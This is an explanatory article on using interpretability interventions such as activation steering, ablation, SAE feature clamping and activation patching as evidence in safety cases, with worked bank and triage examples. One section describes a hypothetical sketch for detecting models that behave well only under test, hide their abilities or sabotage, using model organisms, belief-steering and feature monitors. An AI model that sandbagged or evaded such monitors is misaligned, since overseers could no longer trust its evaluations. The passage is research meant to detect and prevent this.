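# Interpretability interventions as evidence in safety cases for AI systems

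## Safety cases and interventions inside a model

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft. Since about 2024, AI developers and public institutes have started to sketch them for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The most familiar evidence about a language model comes from testing its behaviour by sending it prompts and grading what it writes. Another source is interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal computations produce its output. Researchers can change the numbers inside a model while it runs and observe how the output changes. The result of such an experiment might support a claim that a model is safe enough to summarise patient records or help assess loan applications, depending on the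 details of both the argument and the experiment.

### What a safety case is

The standard definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence. Its guidance page, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), calls for a structured argument, supported by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the safety of a system in a particular use and setting. For example, a program that suggests drug doses may be safe where a pharmacist checks every dose and unsafe where nobody does, so a safety case for the first setting does not cover the second. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a document from a British club of safety engineers, uses the wider term "assurance case" for any argument of this form that a system will operate as intended. Safety cases and security cases are both types of assurance case.

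The UK nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Offshore oil followed after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Before safety cases, regulators in most industries specified what a builder had to do, and the builder showed compliance. Kelly (2003) describes the change in Europe as a transfer of responsibility to developers and operators, who now have to argue that their systems are acceptably safe. They choose the evidence and have to explain why it is enough. Because no fixed list of permitted tests limits that choice, a safety case can include new kinds of evidence, such as an experiment on a model's internals, though some sectors have rules of their own.

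AI companies have taken up safety cases quickly. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024. Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering and law, think the AI field has borrowed the name but dropped much of the method. In older industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the operator retires the system. AI developers mostly wait until a model exists, then argue that testers could find nothing wrong with it. The objection also applies to the experiments described below, because researchers can only run them on a model that is at least partly trained.

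*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that classical safety cases rely on a specification, so engineers know what each part should do and can check that it does so. But nobody writes the behaviour of a language model line by line, and its developers discover many of its capabilities only after training. The paper lists "mechanistic" evidence as one of seven families of evidence for AI safety cases, yet it also states that the internal mechanisms of large neural networks are not interpretable in causal terms. Both statements can hold if mechanistic evidence is partial.

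### Goal Structuring Notation

A long safety case in ordinary prose is hard to check, because the reader has to dig the argument out of the text. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s as a remedy. It is a diagram language in which each claim and each piece of evidence has its own box, and arrows show what supports what. A minimal example, for a household stepladder, needs three lines:

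- Goal: This stepladder will hold an adult who is changing a light bulb.
- Solution: Report of a test with 150 kg on the top step.
- Assumption: Nothing has weakened the ladder since the test.

A goal, drawn as a rectangle, is a claim. A solution, drawn as a circle, is a reference to an item of evidence. The standard requires a full sentence in a goal but a noun phrase in a solution, because a solution makes no claim itself. An assumption, drawn as an oval marked "A", is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported.

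Larger cases need more elements. A context box could limit the ladder claim to level floors indoors. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, describes how a goal is divided into smaller ones. To show that the ladder is safe, not just strong, someone might address each way of falling separately, with sub-goals for breaking, slipping and tipping over. A justification, an oval marked "J", gives the reason for choosing that strategy. Arrows with solid heads connect a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads connect it to its context, assumptions and justifications. The arrows must not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself.

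SCSC states that the notation only documents an argument so that readers can follow and challenge it. Drawing the diagram does not prove the argument. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out that the meaning of the notation remains largely informal, so experts have to judge for themselves how conflicting evidence adds up, or how far a doubtful assumption should lower confidence in the goal above it. Several AI safety cases use another format, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), in which a written argument connects each claim to its evidence.

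If someone has cracked a rail of the stepladder since the test, the test report is still accurate but the goal is false. In a safety case for a language model, the result of an intervention would serve as a solution, as the test report does here. Most of the dispute about such a result concerns the assumptions that connect it to the goal.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a series of layers. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. Llama 2-7B-Chat, the small Meta model that Braun (2025) studied in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers.

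Each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The vector is therefore a running total, and researchers call its path from the first layer to the last the residual stream. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the layers as reading from the stream and writing to it. At the end, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. If a researcher adds something to the stream halfway through, it becomes part of what all later layers read.

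The methods below mostly treat a concept as a direction in this space of numbers, so an activation can lie more or less far along the "refusal" direction. They depend on this being at least roughly true for the concept in question.

### Adding a direction and removing it

Contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery and colleagues introduced in 2024, finds a direction by comparison. The researcher collects pairs of texts that differ only in whether they show some behaviour. One of Braun's datasets concerns short-sighted choices. A prompt offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, as options B and A. One copy of the prompt ends with the answer "B", the short-sighted one, and the other copy ends with "A". The model processes both copies, and the researcher records the activation at the answer letter in a chosen layer (the thirteenth, in Braun's case). The steering direction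 v is the average difference over all N pairs:

v = (1/N) Σ [h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) is the activation for prompt xᵢ with the answer that shows the behaviour, and h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) is the activation for the same prompt with the other answer. Braun used 250 pairs for each direction. Averaging is supposed to cancel what is specific to a single prompt and leave what the pairs share.

To steer, the researcher adds the direction to the activation h at the same layer each time the model produces a token:

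h' = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. A positive value pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative value pushes it away. Steering does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training.

Suppose a toy model has two numbers per activation. The first contrast pair gives (5, 6) for the answer that shows the behaviour and (1, 3) for the other, a difference of (4, 3). The second pair gives (4, 7) and (2, 2), a difference of (2, 5). The average difference is v = (3, 4). A new prompt then produces the activation h = (2, 1). With α = 0.5, steering adds (1.5, 2) and produces h' = (3.5, 3). With α = −0.5, the result is (0.5, −1).

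Ablation means taking something out to see what depends on it. The target can be a whole component of the model, whose output the researcher replaces with zero or with an average value, or it can be a single direction. To remove a direction one first scales it to length one. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so the unit vector is v̂ = (0.6, 0.8). As Braun sets out, any activation splits into a part along such a direction and a part at right angles to it. Ablation subtracts the first part:

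h' = h − (h·v̂)v̂

The dot product h·v̂ measures how far h extends along the direction v̂. For h = (2, 1), it is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) from h leaves h' = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v̂.

The two operations affect other inputs differently. An activation of (4, −3) has no component along v̂, so ablation leaves it unchanged, but steering with α = 0.5 moves it to (5.5, −1). Steering tests whether adding more of the direction is enough to produce the behaviour, while ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the direction being present.

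The technique is a few years old. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues searched for vectors that made the older model GPT-2 reproduce chosen sentences. In 2023, Turner and colleagues obtained a direction from a single pair of prompts by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", and Zou and colleagues proposed a general programme called representation engineering. CAA then used hundreds of pairs instead of one.

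### Clamping a feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies directions without any contrast pairs. It is a separate, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation h into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds an approximation ĥ from that list:

z = σ(hW_enc + b_enc)

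ĥ = zW_dec + b_dec

The W and b terms are set during training. In the version Jørgensen and Hansen use, σ sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero. Training penalises the error in the rebuilt activation and the number of active entries. Each entry of z is called a feature, and each feature f has its own direction d_f, which is one row of W_dec.

Clamping means fixing a feature at a chosen value c. The researcher runs the encoder, overwrites z_f with c, runs the decoder, and then adds back the error h − ĥ, the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to rebuild. Without that last step the intervention would also delete everything the SAE misses. The equations reduce to

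h' = h + (c − z_f)d_f

so clamping is a form of steering in which the strength depends on the input. If the feature stands at 3 and the researcher clamps it at 10, seven units of d_f go into the residual stream. If it already stands at 10, nothing changes. Clamping at zero removes the feature's contribution.

SAE features don't come with labels, so a person or another model has to read the texts that activate a feature and choose a label such as "baseball". Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to user tags on Stack Exchange posts, then clamped the features in Google's model Gemma 2 to see whether the named topic appeared in the model's output. They treat the clamping as a check on the label because it is a causal experiment, while the matching shows only a correlation.

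### Copying activations from one run to another

Activation patching needs no direction at all. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, for example "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model runs on the first prompt, and the researcher saves its activations. The model then runs on the second prompt, and at one layer ℓ and one token position t the researcher overwrites the activation with the saved one:

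h'(ℓ, t) in the second run = h(ℓ, t) from the first run

If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that location carries information about the landmark that later layers use. Repeating the procedure for every layer and position maps where the information travels.

Researchers usually express the effect of patching as a fraction of the difference between the two prompts' scores. If the score for "Paris" over "Rome" is +4 on the first prompt and −4 on the second, and patching one location raises the second score to +2, the patch has recovered 6 of the 8 points, or 75% of the difference. A patched activation is one the model produced on a different prompt, whereas steering can create a vector that no prompt would produce. But patching copies the whole activation, so it does not identify which part caused the effect.

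### Reading an activation and changing it

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes an activation h as input and doesn't change how the model runs. It computes w·h + b, with w and b fitted on labelled examples, and compares the result with a threshold. Its output might be "this statement is true" or "this user sounds angry".

An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activation, but not that the model uses it. In the toy model above, a probe with w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0 gives 7.8 and 8.0 for the two answers that show the behaviour and 3.0 and 2.8 for the two that do not, so a threshold of 5 sorts all four correctly. Now suppose that the later layers respond only to the quantity 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the two numbers in the activation. This quantity is 1 for the original activation, h = (2, 1), and remains 1 after steering to (3.5, 3) or ablation to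 (0.8, −0.6). The direction therefore has no influence on the output even though the probe classifies every answer correctly, and only the intervention reveals this.

Researchers therefore often use a probe first and then an intervention. Nanda and colleagues did so in 2023 with Othello-GPT, a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes could read the state of the board from the model's activations. When the researchers added or subtracted the probe directions, the model's predicted moves changed, which showed that it was using the board state to choose them.

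Inference-Time Intervention, from Li and colleagues in the same year, applied the same order of work to truthfulness. They used probes to find the attention heads (units that move information between tokens) whose activations best predicted a truthful answer, with accuracy of up to 83.3%, and then shifted the activations in those heads. This raised the Alpaca model's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii (2024) ask in their course notes, *Steering*, whether these heads compute truth or merely detect patterns that go along with it. The higher score shows that the shifted activations influence the answers, which probe accuracy alone could not have shown, but it doesn't establish what those activations represent.

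### Who can run these experiments

Behavioural testing needs only a query interface, through which a customer sends prompts and receives text. Everything else needs more:

| Method | Access to activations | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test | None | Prompts and a way to grade the replies |
| Linear probe | Read | Labelled examples |
| CAA steering | Read, to build the direction; write, to add it | Contrast pairs |
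| Ablation of a direction | Read and write | A direction from some other method |
| SAE clamping | Read and write | An SAE trained on the same model and layer |
| Activation patching | Read and write | Matched prompts |

Anyone with a model's weights can do all of this on their own computers. Small models need only modest compute. Jørgensen and Hansen report that most of their experiments fit within 24 hours on a single machine with Nvidia H100 chips. Developers of closed models can run the same experiments internally. They could also let an outside auditor read and write activations without handing over the weights.

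A hospital or bank that rents a closed model through a query interface cannot intervene inside the model without the developer's help. It may not even know which model it is using, because providers can update such models without notice and their customers have no control over this, as Lee and colleagues note. An intervention result is specific to the weights it was obtained on, so a customer citing one also needs to know that those weights are still in use.

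## What an intervention result could show in a safety case

An intervention result supports a claim in a safety case only if an argument connects the two. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI framework for putting evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, without arguing that the evidence supports it. The same mistake is easy to make with interventions, because a chart in which behaviour rises and falls with steering strength looks conclusive. Whether it is conclusive depends on the claim. An intervention can play at least four roles in a safety case, and each needs its own argument.

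### Four roles for an intervention

A bank might use an assistant that reads loan applications and recommends approval or refusal. The bank might claim that the assistant recommends refusal because its activations represent a high level of debt. To test this, researchers find a direction in the activations that seems to represent debt. Refusals rise on applications where they add the direction and fall on those where they remove it. Inferring the bank's claim from this result assumes that the direction also produces refusals when researchers leave it alone. The inference fails if the assistant normally recommends refusal through a different mechanism, or if the direction represents something else, such as low income.

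An intervention can also serve as a stress test, in which researchers strengthen or remove a suspected cause of bad behaviour and see whether the behaviour changes. Suppose the bank worries that the assistant would recommend refusal more often if an application made clear that the applicant was a recent immigrant, but few of its test applications do. Researchers add a vector for "recent immigrant" to the model's activations as it processes a thousand ordinary applications, and the recommendations stay the same. The bank concludes that the assistant will not discriminate against recent immigrants. This assumes that the vector puts the model in the same state as a real application from a recent immigrant would. The result does not support the claim if the vector creates a state that no real application produces, or if it was too weak to affect anything. The bank would therefore need to show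 that the same vector at the same strength changes something it should, such as the model's answer to a question about where the applicant was born.

If the recommendations do change, the bank may try to correct the assistant by removing the direction. The bank would then claim that the corrected assistant treats matched applications alike. It would support this claim with an ordinary comparison of results before and after the correction, on applications not used to build the direction. The claim fails if the fault returns when applicants word things differently, or if the correction causes a new fault.

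Steering may also fail as a repair. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) tried to improve how two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, judge compliance with regulations. Each model was steered at four strengths on two groups of cases, giving 16 comparisons with the unsteered models. No setting significantly improved accuracy. On the group of cases the researchers hoped to recover, the smaller model did best without steering. Several negative strengths appeared to do harm, but the researchers treat this result as exploratory because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. Sixteen independent tests at the 5% level have a 56% chance of at least one false alarm.

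The bank could also use the intervention as a safeguard by keeping the correction running in the product and removing the direction from every application. The claim then covers all future applications, so the argument has to justify generalizing from a test sample to everything customers might send. It also has to show that the correction is always on and still fits the model. A model update could immediately make the correction ineffective, because the direction comes from the old weights. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), a study of which activations to build steering directions from, recommends task-specific safety checks and tests for unintended changes in any practical system that uses steering.

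### Testing an altered model

When the bank repairs its assistant or adds a safeguard, it tests the model it then ships, so the evidence and the claim are about the same model. When it confirms a mechanism or runs a stress test, it experiments on an altered model, but the claim is about the unaltered one that customers will use. More data from the altered model, however much the bank collects, can't show that the results hold for the unaltered one.

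Adding a steering direction to a model's activations shows how the later layers respond to a signal that the researcher supplied, but not whether real inputs ever produce that signal. The test button on a simple smoke alarm has the same limit. Pressing it shows that the battery, horn and wiring work, but not that smoke would set off the alarm, because the button bypasses the sensor, which dust may have blocked.

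Ablation can remove only what is present, so if removing a direction changes the output, the input produced a component along that direction and later layers responded to its loss. The component may still have little to do with the content of the input. Activations can have a large component along some direction for every input, relevant or not, and removing it would disturb the model on all those inputs.

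Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an intervention on a variable also changes how the rest of the network processes it. The measured effect may therefore depend on where a patch came from, how the researcher inserted it or how strongly they applied it.

### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims with a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates three kinds of causal question. A survey, *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), illustrates them with medicine. What we can learn about a disease from a symptom is a question about association, which observation can answer. Whether taking an aspirin will cure my headache is a question about intervention. Whether the aspirin stopped my headache is a counterfactual question, because it concerns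 what would have happened to me without the pill. Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) adds that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

Joshi and colleagues apply this to refusal, the behaviour in which a model declines a harmful request:

| Evidence | Question | What it licenses | What it does not license |
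|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Do certain activations go along with refusal? | One can decode refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Can we induce refusal by changing activations? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold against new tricks |
| Counterfactual | On a prompt that tricked the model, what change would have made it refuse? | On this run, the change would have caused a refusal | The same change works on other prompts |

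Steering, ablation and patching all provide interventional evidence. A successful patch shows that changing some component is sufficient to shift the output on average. It does not show that the component is necessary, because the model may have other routes to the same output, or that it is the only component that would work. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing both whether an intervention can restore a behaviour and whether one can disrupt it, as a practical step towards establishing necessity.

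A steering vector that reliably shifts a model towards politeness is a "control handle", a means of changing the behaviour. This result alone does not show that the model represents politeness along that vector and uses it to compute its replies, although researchers often conclude that it does. The vector may mix several concepts, many other vectors may work equally well, and the steered model may produce polite text through a process it does not normally use. The stronger conclusion would need further evidence, for example that the vector works on other kinds of text and that its effect is specific to politeness.

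Safety cases often need an answer about a single case, such as whether the assistant would have refused this applicant without the debt signal. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a counterfactual question, which requires stating what stays fixed when the signal changes. Such questions are in one respect easier to test in language models than in medicine. A researcher can't undo a treatment a patient has already had, but can rerun the same application with the same random seed and change only the activation. The rerun shows what the edit does to this application, but not that the edit removed the debt signal and nothing else, which the bank's claim requires.

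Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for judging interpretability methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks, which would require less causal theory. This standard is attractive for a repair or a safeguard, because the claim is about what the corrected model does. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practice task is informative about other tasks only if it rules out explanations that fit the practice results but fail later. This objection is strongest when the test cases are few or unlike the real ones. Extensive testing on real cases relies less on theory, and Joshi and colleagues accept that it partly addresses reliability in deployment.

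Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how researchers word their claims, covering 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. In roughly half, a reader could take the wording to assert more than the method supported. This figure is uncertain because a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the first round of coding, and because the result depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes". They attribute the problem to the field's immature vocabulary, not faulty findings. The risk is that someone copies such a sentence into a safety case and a regulator relies on the stronger reading.

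### Earlier argument patterns

Ward and Habli (2020) published a reusable argument about interpretability before activation steering became common. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* sets out the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Its top goal is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context, with blanks for the model, the kind of interpretability and the context. The developer has to show that the interpretation method is right, that explanations reach the right audience at the right time and in the right setting, and that the audience can understand their format. To be right, the method has to explain the right thing and be faithful, which means that it reflects how the model actually works and does not merely satisfy readers.

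Ward and Habli's example is a DeepMind system for eye disease. One neural network turns a scan of the retina into a map of tissue types, and another turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians can look at the map, which resembles a step in their own procedure. Ward and Habli count the map as faithful by definition because it is a step in the system. This claim is modest because both networks remain uninterpreted. The network that makes the diagnosis could still respond to the wrong part of an accurate map.

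Intervention results would belong under the claim of faithfulness. Ward and Habli list three problems with explanations that people construct for a finished model: they do not capture causal relationships, they cannot show which of several well-fitting explanations is correct, and they can change a great deal after a small change to the input. An intervention helps with the first problem but does not by itself solve the other two. Even a faithful explanation does not show that a system is safe, since a clinician can fully understand a system that is dangerous. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) places explainability methods in a safety argument and similarly finds them valuable but not sufficient in themselves to assure safety.

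Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a more ambitious sketch in 2024. In its scenario, a developer cannot rule out that a model could cause a catastrophe, or that it would behave well only during testing. All the evidence in the sketch is hypothetical, and Anthropic states that none of the three sketches in its post fully addresses the risk of sabotage.

In the interpretability sketch, the developer uses interventions to confirm that SAE features linked to deception or harmful plans help to cause misbehaviour. The developer deactivates these features in three "model organisms", models that researchers have deliberately made to misbehave, and draws this conclusion if the misbehaviour stops in all three. This evidence is indirect because the researchers alter the model they test, and that model is a stand-in for the one the developer wants to release. Anthropic acknowledges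 that real misalignment may arise differently than it did in the stand-ins.

The sketch also includes a stress test. Before each task, the developer inserts a statement that the model is either dealing with a real person while nobody is monitoring or being tested before release. The developer then steers features related to truth so that the model behaves as if the statement were true. A model that hides its abilities during tests should perform better in the supposed deployment than in the supposed test. The developer also sets traps that give the model an opportunity to do harm, and checks whether it does.

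If the model behaves the same in both conditions, the steering may not have worked, which is the same doubt the bank faced about its thousand unchanged recommendations. The sketch therefore calls for separate experiments, in similar settings, to check that steering the truth features changes behaviour in the way a changed belief would. These checks may not remove another weakness that Anthropic lists, which is that steering could produce highly unusual activations, and these alone might change the model's behaviour.

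The sketch also depends on "features of high concern", such as one for the intent to carry out a harmful plan. The developer ends any session in which such a feature activates, and withdraws the model if this happens more than a handful of times. Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, objected that these features would be very hard to find. They must almost never activate in ordinary use, but an SAE generally learns only features that activate on its training inputs, and researchers need examples of a feature activating to label it. Researchers would have to provoke the features, for instance by running the model on transcripts of harmful behaviour or by steering it towards misbehaviour, and then hope that the same features activate when the deployed model misbehaves without being provoked. The objection applies to interventions as well as monitoring, because researchers have to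 find a feature before they can deactivate it.

Anthropic also raises the opposite problem, that a feature for harmful plans would probably activate whenever the model writes about a villain such as Voldemort. A rule that combines features might help, for example by ignoring the harmful-plan feature when a second feature indicates that the plan belongs to a fictional character. Developers would then have to find and validate both features.

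### A worked example: the triage assistant

Suppose a general practice uses an assistant to sort messages from patients. It either escalates a message to a nurse or leaves it in a queue. The developer claims that the assistant escalates messages that describe an emergency, because it represents clinical hazard internally. In GSN, the argument could look like this:

- Goal G1: The assistant escalates messages that describe an emergency.
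- Context C1: A nurse reads escalated messages at once and the rest on the next morning.
- Strategy ST1: Argument from what causes the assistant to escalate.
- Justification J1: No test set contains every way of describing an emergency, so a cause that does not depend on wording would support the claim for messages nobody has tested.
- Goal G2: The assistant escalates these messages because it represents clinical hazard internally.
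- Strategy ST2: Argument from raising and lowering the suspected cause.
- Goal G3: Adding the hazard direction raises escalation.
- Solution SN1: Results of the addition experiment.
- Goal G4: Removing the hazard direction lowers escalation.
- Solution SN2: Results of the removal experiment.

ST1 connects G1 to G2, and ST2 connects G2 to G3 and G4, each of which rests on its own solution. Let the experiments use 200 emergency messages and 200 routine ones, with these invented results:

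| | Emergencies escalated | Routine messages escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered assistant | 180 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Hazard direction added | 188 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Hazard direction removed | 70 of 200 | 10 of 200 |

G3 and G4 do little more than restate the table, so few people would dispute them. Even if G2 is also true, the unaltered assistant leaves 20 of the 200 emergencies until the next morning. An assistant can represent hazard and still miss some of it, so a real safety case would need behavioural tests under G1 alongside this branch.

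The move from G3 and G4 to G2, and from there to patients' actual messages, depends on five assumptions:

1. The effect holds input by input, not only on average. Adding the direction raised the number of escalated emergencies by 8. That could mean 8 messages gained and none lost, or 12 gained and 4 lost. In those 4, a stronger hazard signal made escalation less likely, so G2 gives the wrong account of how the assistant handles them.

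2. Nothing else that matters changes. Suppose that removing the direction causes the assistant to write garbled replies, and that the scoring program counts a garbled reply as "not escalated". The fall from 180 to 70 would then measure general damage to the model.

3. The direction represents hazard and not something correlated with it. If the emergencies in the contrast pairs mostly come from panicking patients, the direction may represent panic. The table could look exactly the same. But the assistant might then miss a patient who calmly mentions that his chest has felt tight since lunch and asks for an appointment next week. Joshi and colleagues describe the same problem with honesty and formality, which nobody can tell apart on a set of examples where the two always occur together. A failure here also removes the reason for using an internal argument at all, since J1 promised a cause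 that does not depend on wording.

4. The effect exceeds that of well-matched control directions. Adding the hazard direction raised the escalation of routine messages by 100. If random directions of the same length raise it by 75, then only 25 of those extra escalations can count as evidence about this direction in particular. *SteerCheck* (2026), an audit method for attributing steering effects to the right direction, reports its failed checks along with its successes, and its authors avoid presenting it as a safety guarantee.

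5. The result carries over to the deployed model on real cases. The practice may run a later version of the model, or give it different instructions. Its patients make spelling mistakes and describe two problems in one message. Joshi and colleagues discuss this under the name "transportability", the question of when a causal effect found in one setting holds in another. They think interpretability research has largely failed to adopt the tools that causal inference offers for answering it.

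The importance of each assumption depends on the intervention's role. If the practice stops trying to explain the assistant and instead deploys it with the hazard direction permanently added, as a safeguard against missed emergencies, assumptions 3 and 4 matter much less. Patients benefit if the steered assistant catches more emergencies, whatever the direction represents.

In practice, Assumption 2 is a question of staffing. In a real inbox, perhaps 1 in 100 messages might be an emergency, so 10,000 messages would include 100 emergencies. At the rates in the table, the unaltered assistant would escalate 90 of those emergencies and 990 routine messages. The steered assistant would escalate 94 emergencies and 5,940 routine messages. The nurse would have to read nearly 5,000 more messages right away to find 4 more emergencies, and the delay could easily harm more patients than the safeguard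 helps.

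## How steering changes behaviour, intended and unintended

Suppose researchers steer a model on 100 inputs and measure how far each answer moves towards the behaviour they want. The change is +2 on 60 inputs, −1 on 30 and 0 on 10. The average is (60 × 2 − 30 × 1) / 100 = +0.9, so the steering appears to work, although it moved 30 answers in the wrong direction. Assumption 1 in the triage example, that the effect holds input by input, is therefore false here, and a safety case that cites only the average would not show this. Testing assumption 2, that nothing else that matters changes, requires separate measurements because these 100 scores cover only the intended behaviour.

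### Reversals on individual inputs

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how often steering goes the wrong way. They applied CAA to Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. For each question, the researchers took the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted the logit of the other answer:

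m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

The effect of steering on that question is the change in m. If the movements in the invented example are changes in m, and each answer starts with a probability of 50%, then +2 raises the probability of the desired answer to 88% and −1 lowers it to 27%.

The researchers also built directions from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether the answer was already attached, whether an instruction encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and whether five worked examples came first. All seven types produced a positive average effect, and none was clearly the best. But on about a third of the test questions, steering moved the model away from the intended behaviour, much as Tan and colleagues had found in 2024. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset, and a direction with no systematic effect would produce about 50%.

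These figures count every negative change as a reversal, however small. A model that prefers the desired answer by 5 can lose 1 and still choose it, so steering did not necessarily make a third of the answers wrong. A small change could still make the model choose the wrong answer on a borderline input, so the developer of the triage assistant would need to count the messages whose outcome changed in each direction.

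Collecting more contrast pairs would probably not prevent these reversals. Braun and colleagues compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Directions computed from different samples of 200 to 500 training examples of the same prompt type had similarities above 0.99. The directions in the main experiment came from 250 examples, so they were already stable, but they still caused reversals.

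### What predicts a reliable direction

The behaviour mattered more than the type of prompt, and Braun and colleagues looked for the reason in the activations. They calculated the cosine similarity between each contrast pair's difference and the average difference, which is the steering direction. In the toy model from the introduction to steering, the two differences were (4, 3) and (2, 5), with an average of (3, 4). Their similarities to that average are 0.96 and about 0.97, so both point in nearly the same direction as it does. If the second difference had been (−4, 3), the average would have been (0, 3) and both similarities would have fallen to 0.6, because the first numbers, 4 and −4, cancel out in the average.

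They also measured how well the direction separates activations that show the behaviour from those that do not. They projected the activations onto the line through the two group averages and rescaled it so that the averages lay at +1 and −1. The discriminability index d′ divides the distance between the averages by the spread σ within the groups:

d′ = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / σ

If both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and about 2% of activations fall on the wrong side of zero. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and about 31% fall on the wrong side.

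Higher agreement and better separation were each associated with larger average effects and fewer reversals. In a thesis that extends this work, Braun concludes that CAA is unreliable because a single straight direction is too simple to approximate many behaviours. Developers can calculate agreement and separation from the contrast pairs alone and reject a poor direction before steering. However, the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and one small model from 2023. Developers can use it to rank directions by likely reliability, but not to estimate how many of a general practice's patient messages a given direction would push the wrong way.

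### Why steering may have no effect

Steering can also fail by doing nothing. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, explains such failures with a technique called the logit lens. A model turns its final activation into scores for the next token, and the logit lens applies the same conversion to activations from earlier layers. If the correct answer already comes out on top at some layer, the information there is in a form that the model's output stage can use directly. Billa also trained a small neural network at each layer to recover answers that the direct conversion missed. The two readings together distinguish three situations:

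- Neither reading recovers the answer. The concept is not yet present at that layer, and no steering method can work there.
- Only the trained network recovers it. The information is present, but a direction built from average differences fails. SAE features might succeed, though Billa did not test this.
- The direct conversion recovers it. Steering with an average difference works.

On geography prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", the trained network recovered every answer from Gemma 2's activations, while the direct conversion recovered 28% at its best layer.

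Billa then compared 24 concepts in five models, using prompts with two possible answers and matched formats. A concept's best logit-lens accuracy correlated with its largest steering effect, with rank correlations from 0.86 to 0.91. Continents were easy to steer, while steering hardly affected most concepts involving odd and even numbers. Part of the correlation is trivial, because a concept with an accuracy of zero also has a steering effect near zero. Among the remaining concepts, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two smaller models but stayed high in larger ones. All the answers were single tokens, so the method remains largely untested on behaviour that unfolds over a whole reply.

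The effect of steering also depended on the layer. When Billa steered Gemma 2 from London towards Paris at layer 22, the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at layer 13, in the middle of the model where researchers usually steer, had no effect. The accuracy of an ordinary linear probe didn't show which layers would work, because the probe classified the concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect.

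In the bank's stress test, steering with a vector for "recent immigrant" left a thousand recommendations unchanged. The assistant might ignore immigration status, or the researchers might have steered at a layer where the vector could not affect the output. A safety case that relies on a null result should therefore report which layers the researchers tried.

### Too little and too much

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often steering succeeds in free text. They steered three small models towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts, at many strengths and with two ways of finding the steering direction, which produced 1.4 million outputs. A language model classified each output as under-steered, successful or over-steered. For the question "What is machine learning?" and the concept "contains emojis", an under-steered answer has no emojis, a successful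 one explains machine learning and includes some, and an over-steered one is just a string of emojis.

Success rates were between 11% and 23%, depending on the model and method. These rates average over every strength the researchers tried, including many far too weak or too strong, so a well-tuned attempt would do better. Surface features such as emojis and capital letters were harder to produce than a persona or a topic. As strength rose, under-steering became rarer and over-steering more common, so success first rose and then fell. For some concepts, the usable range of strengths was so narrow that a small increase took the model from under-steered to over-steered.

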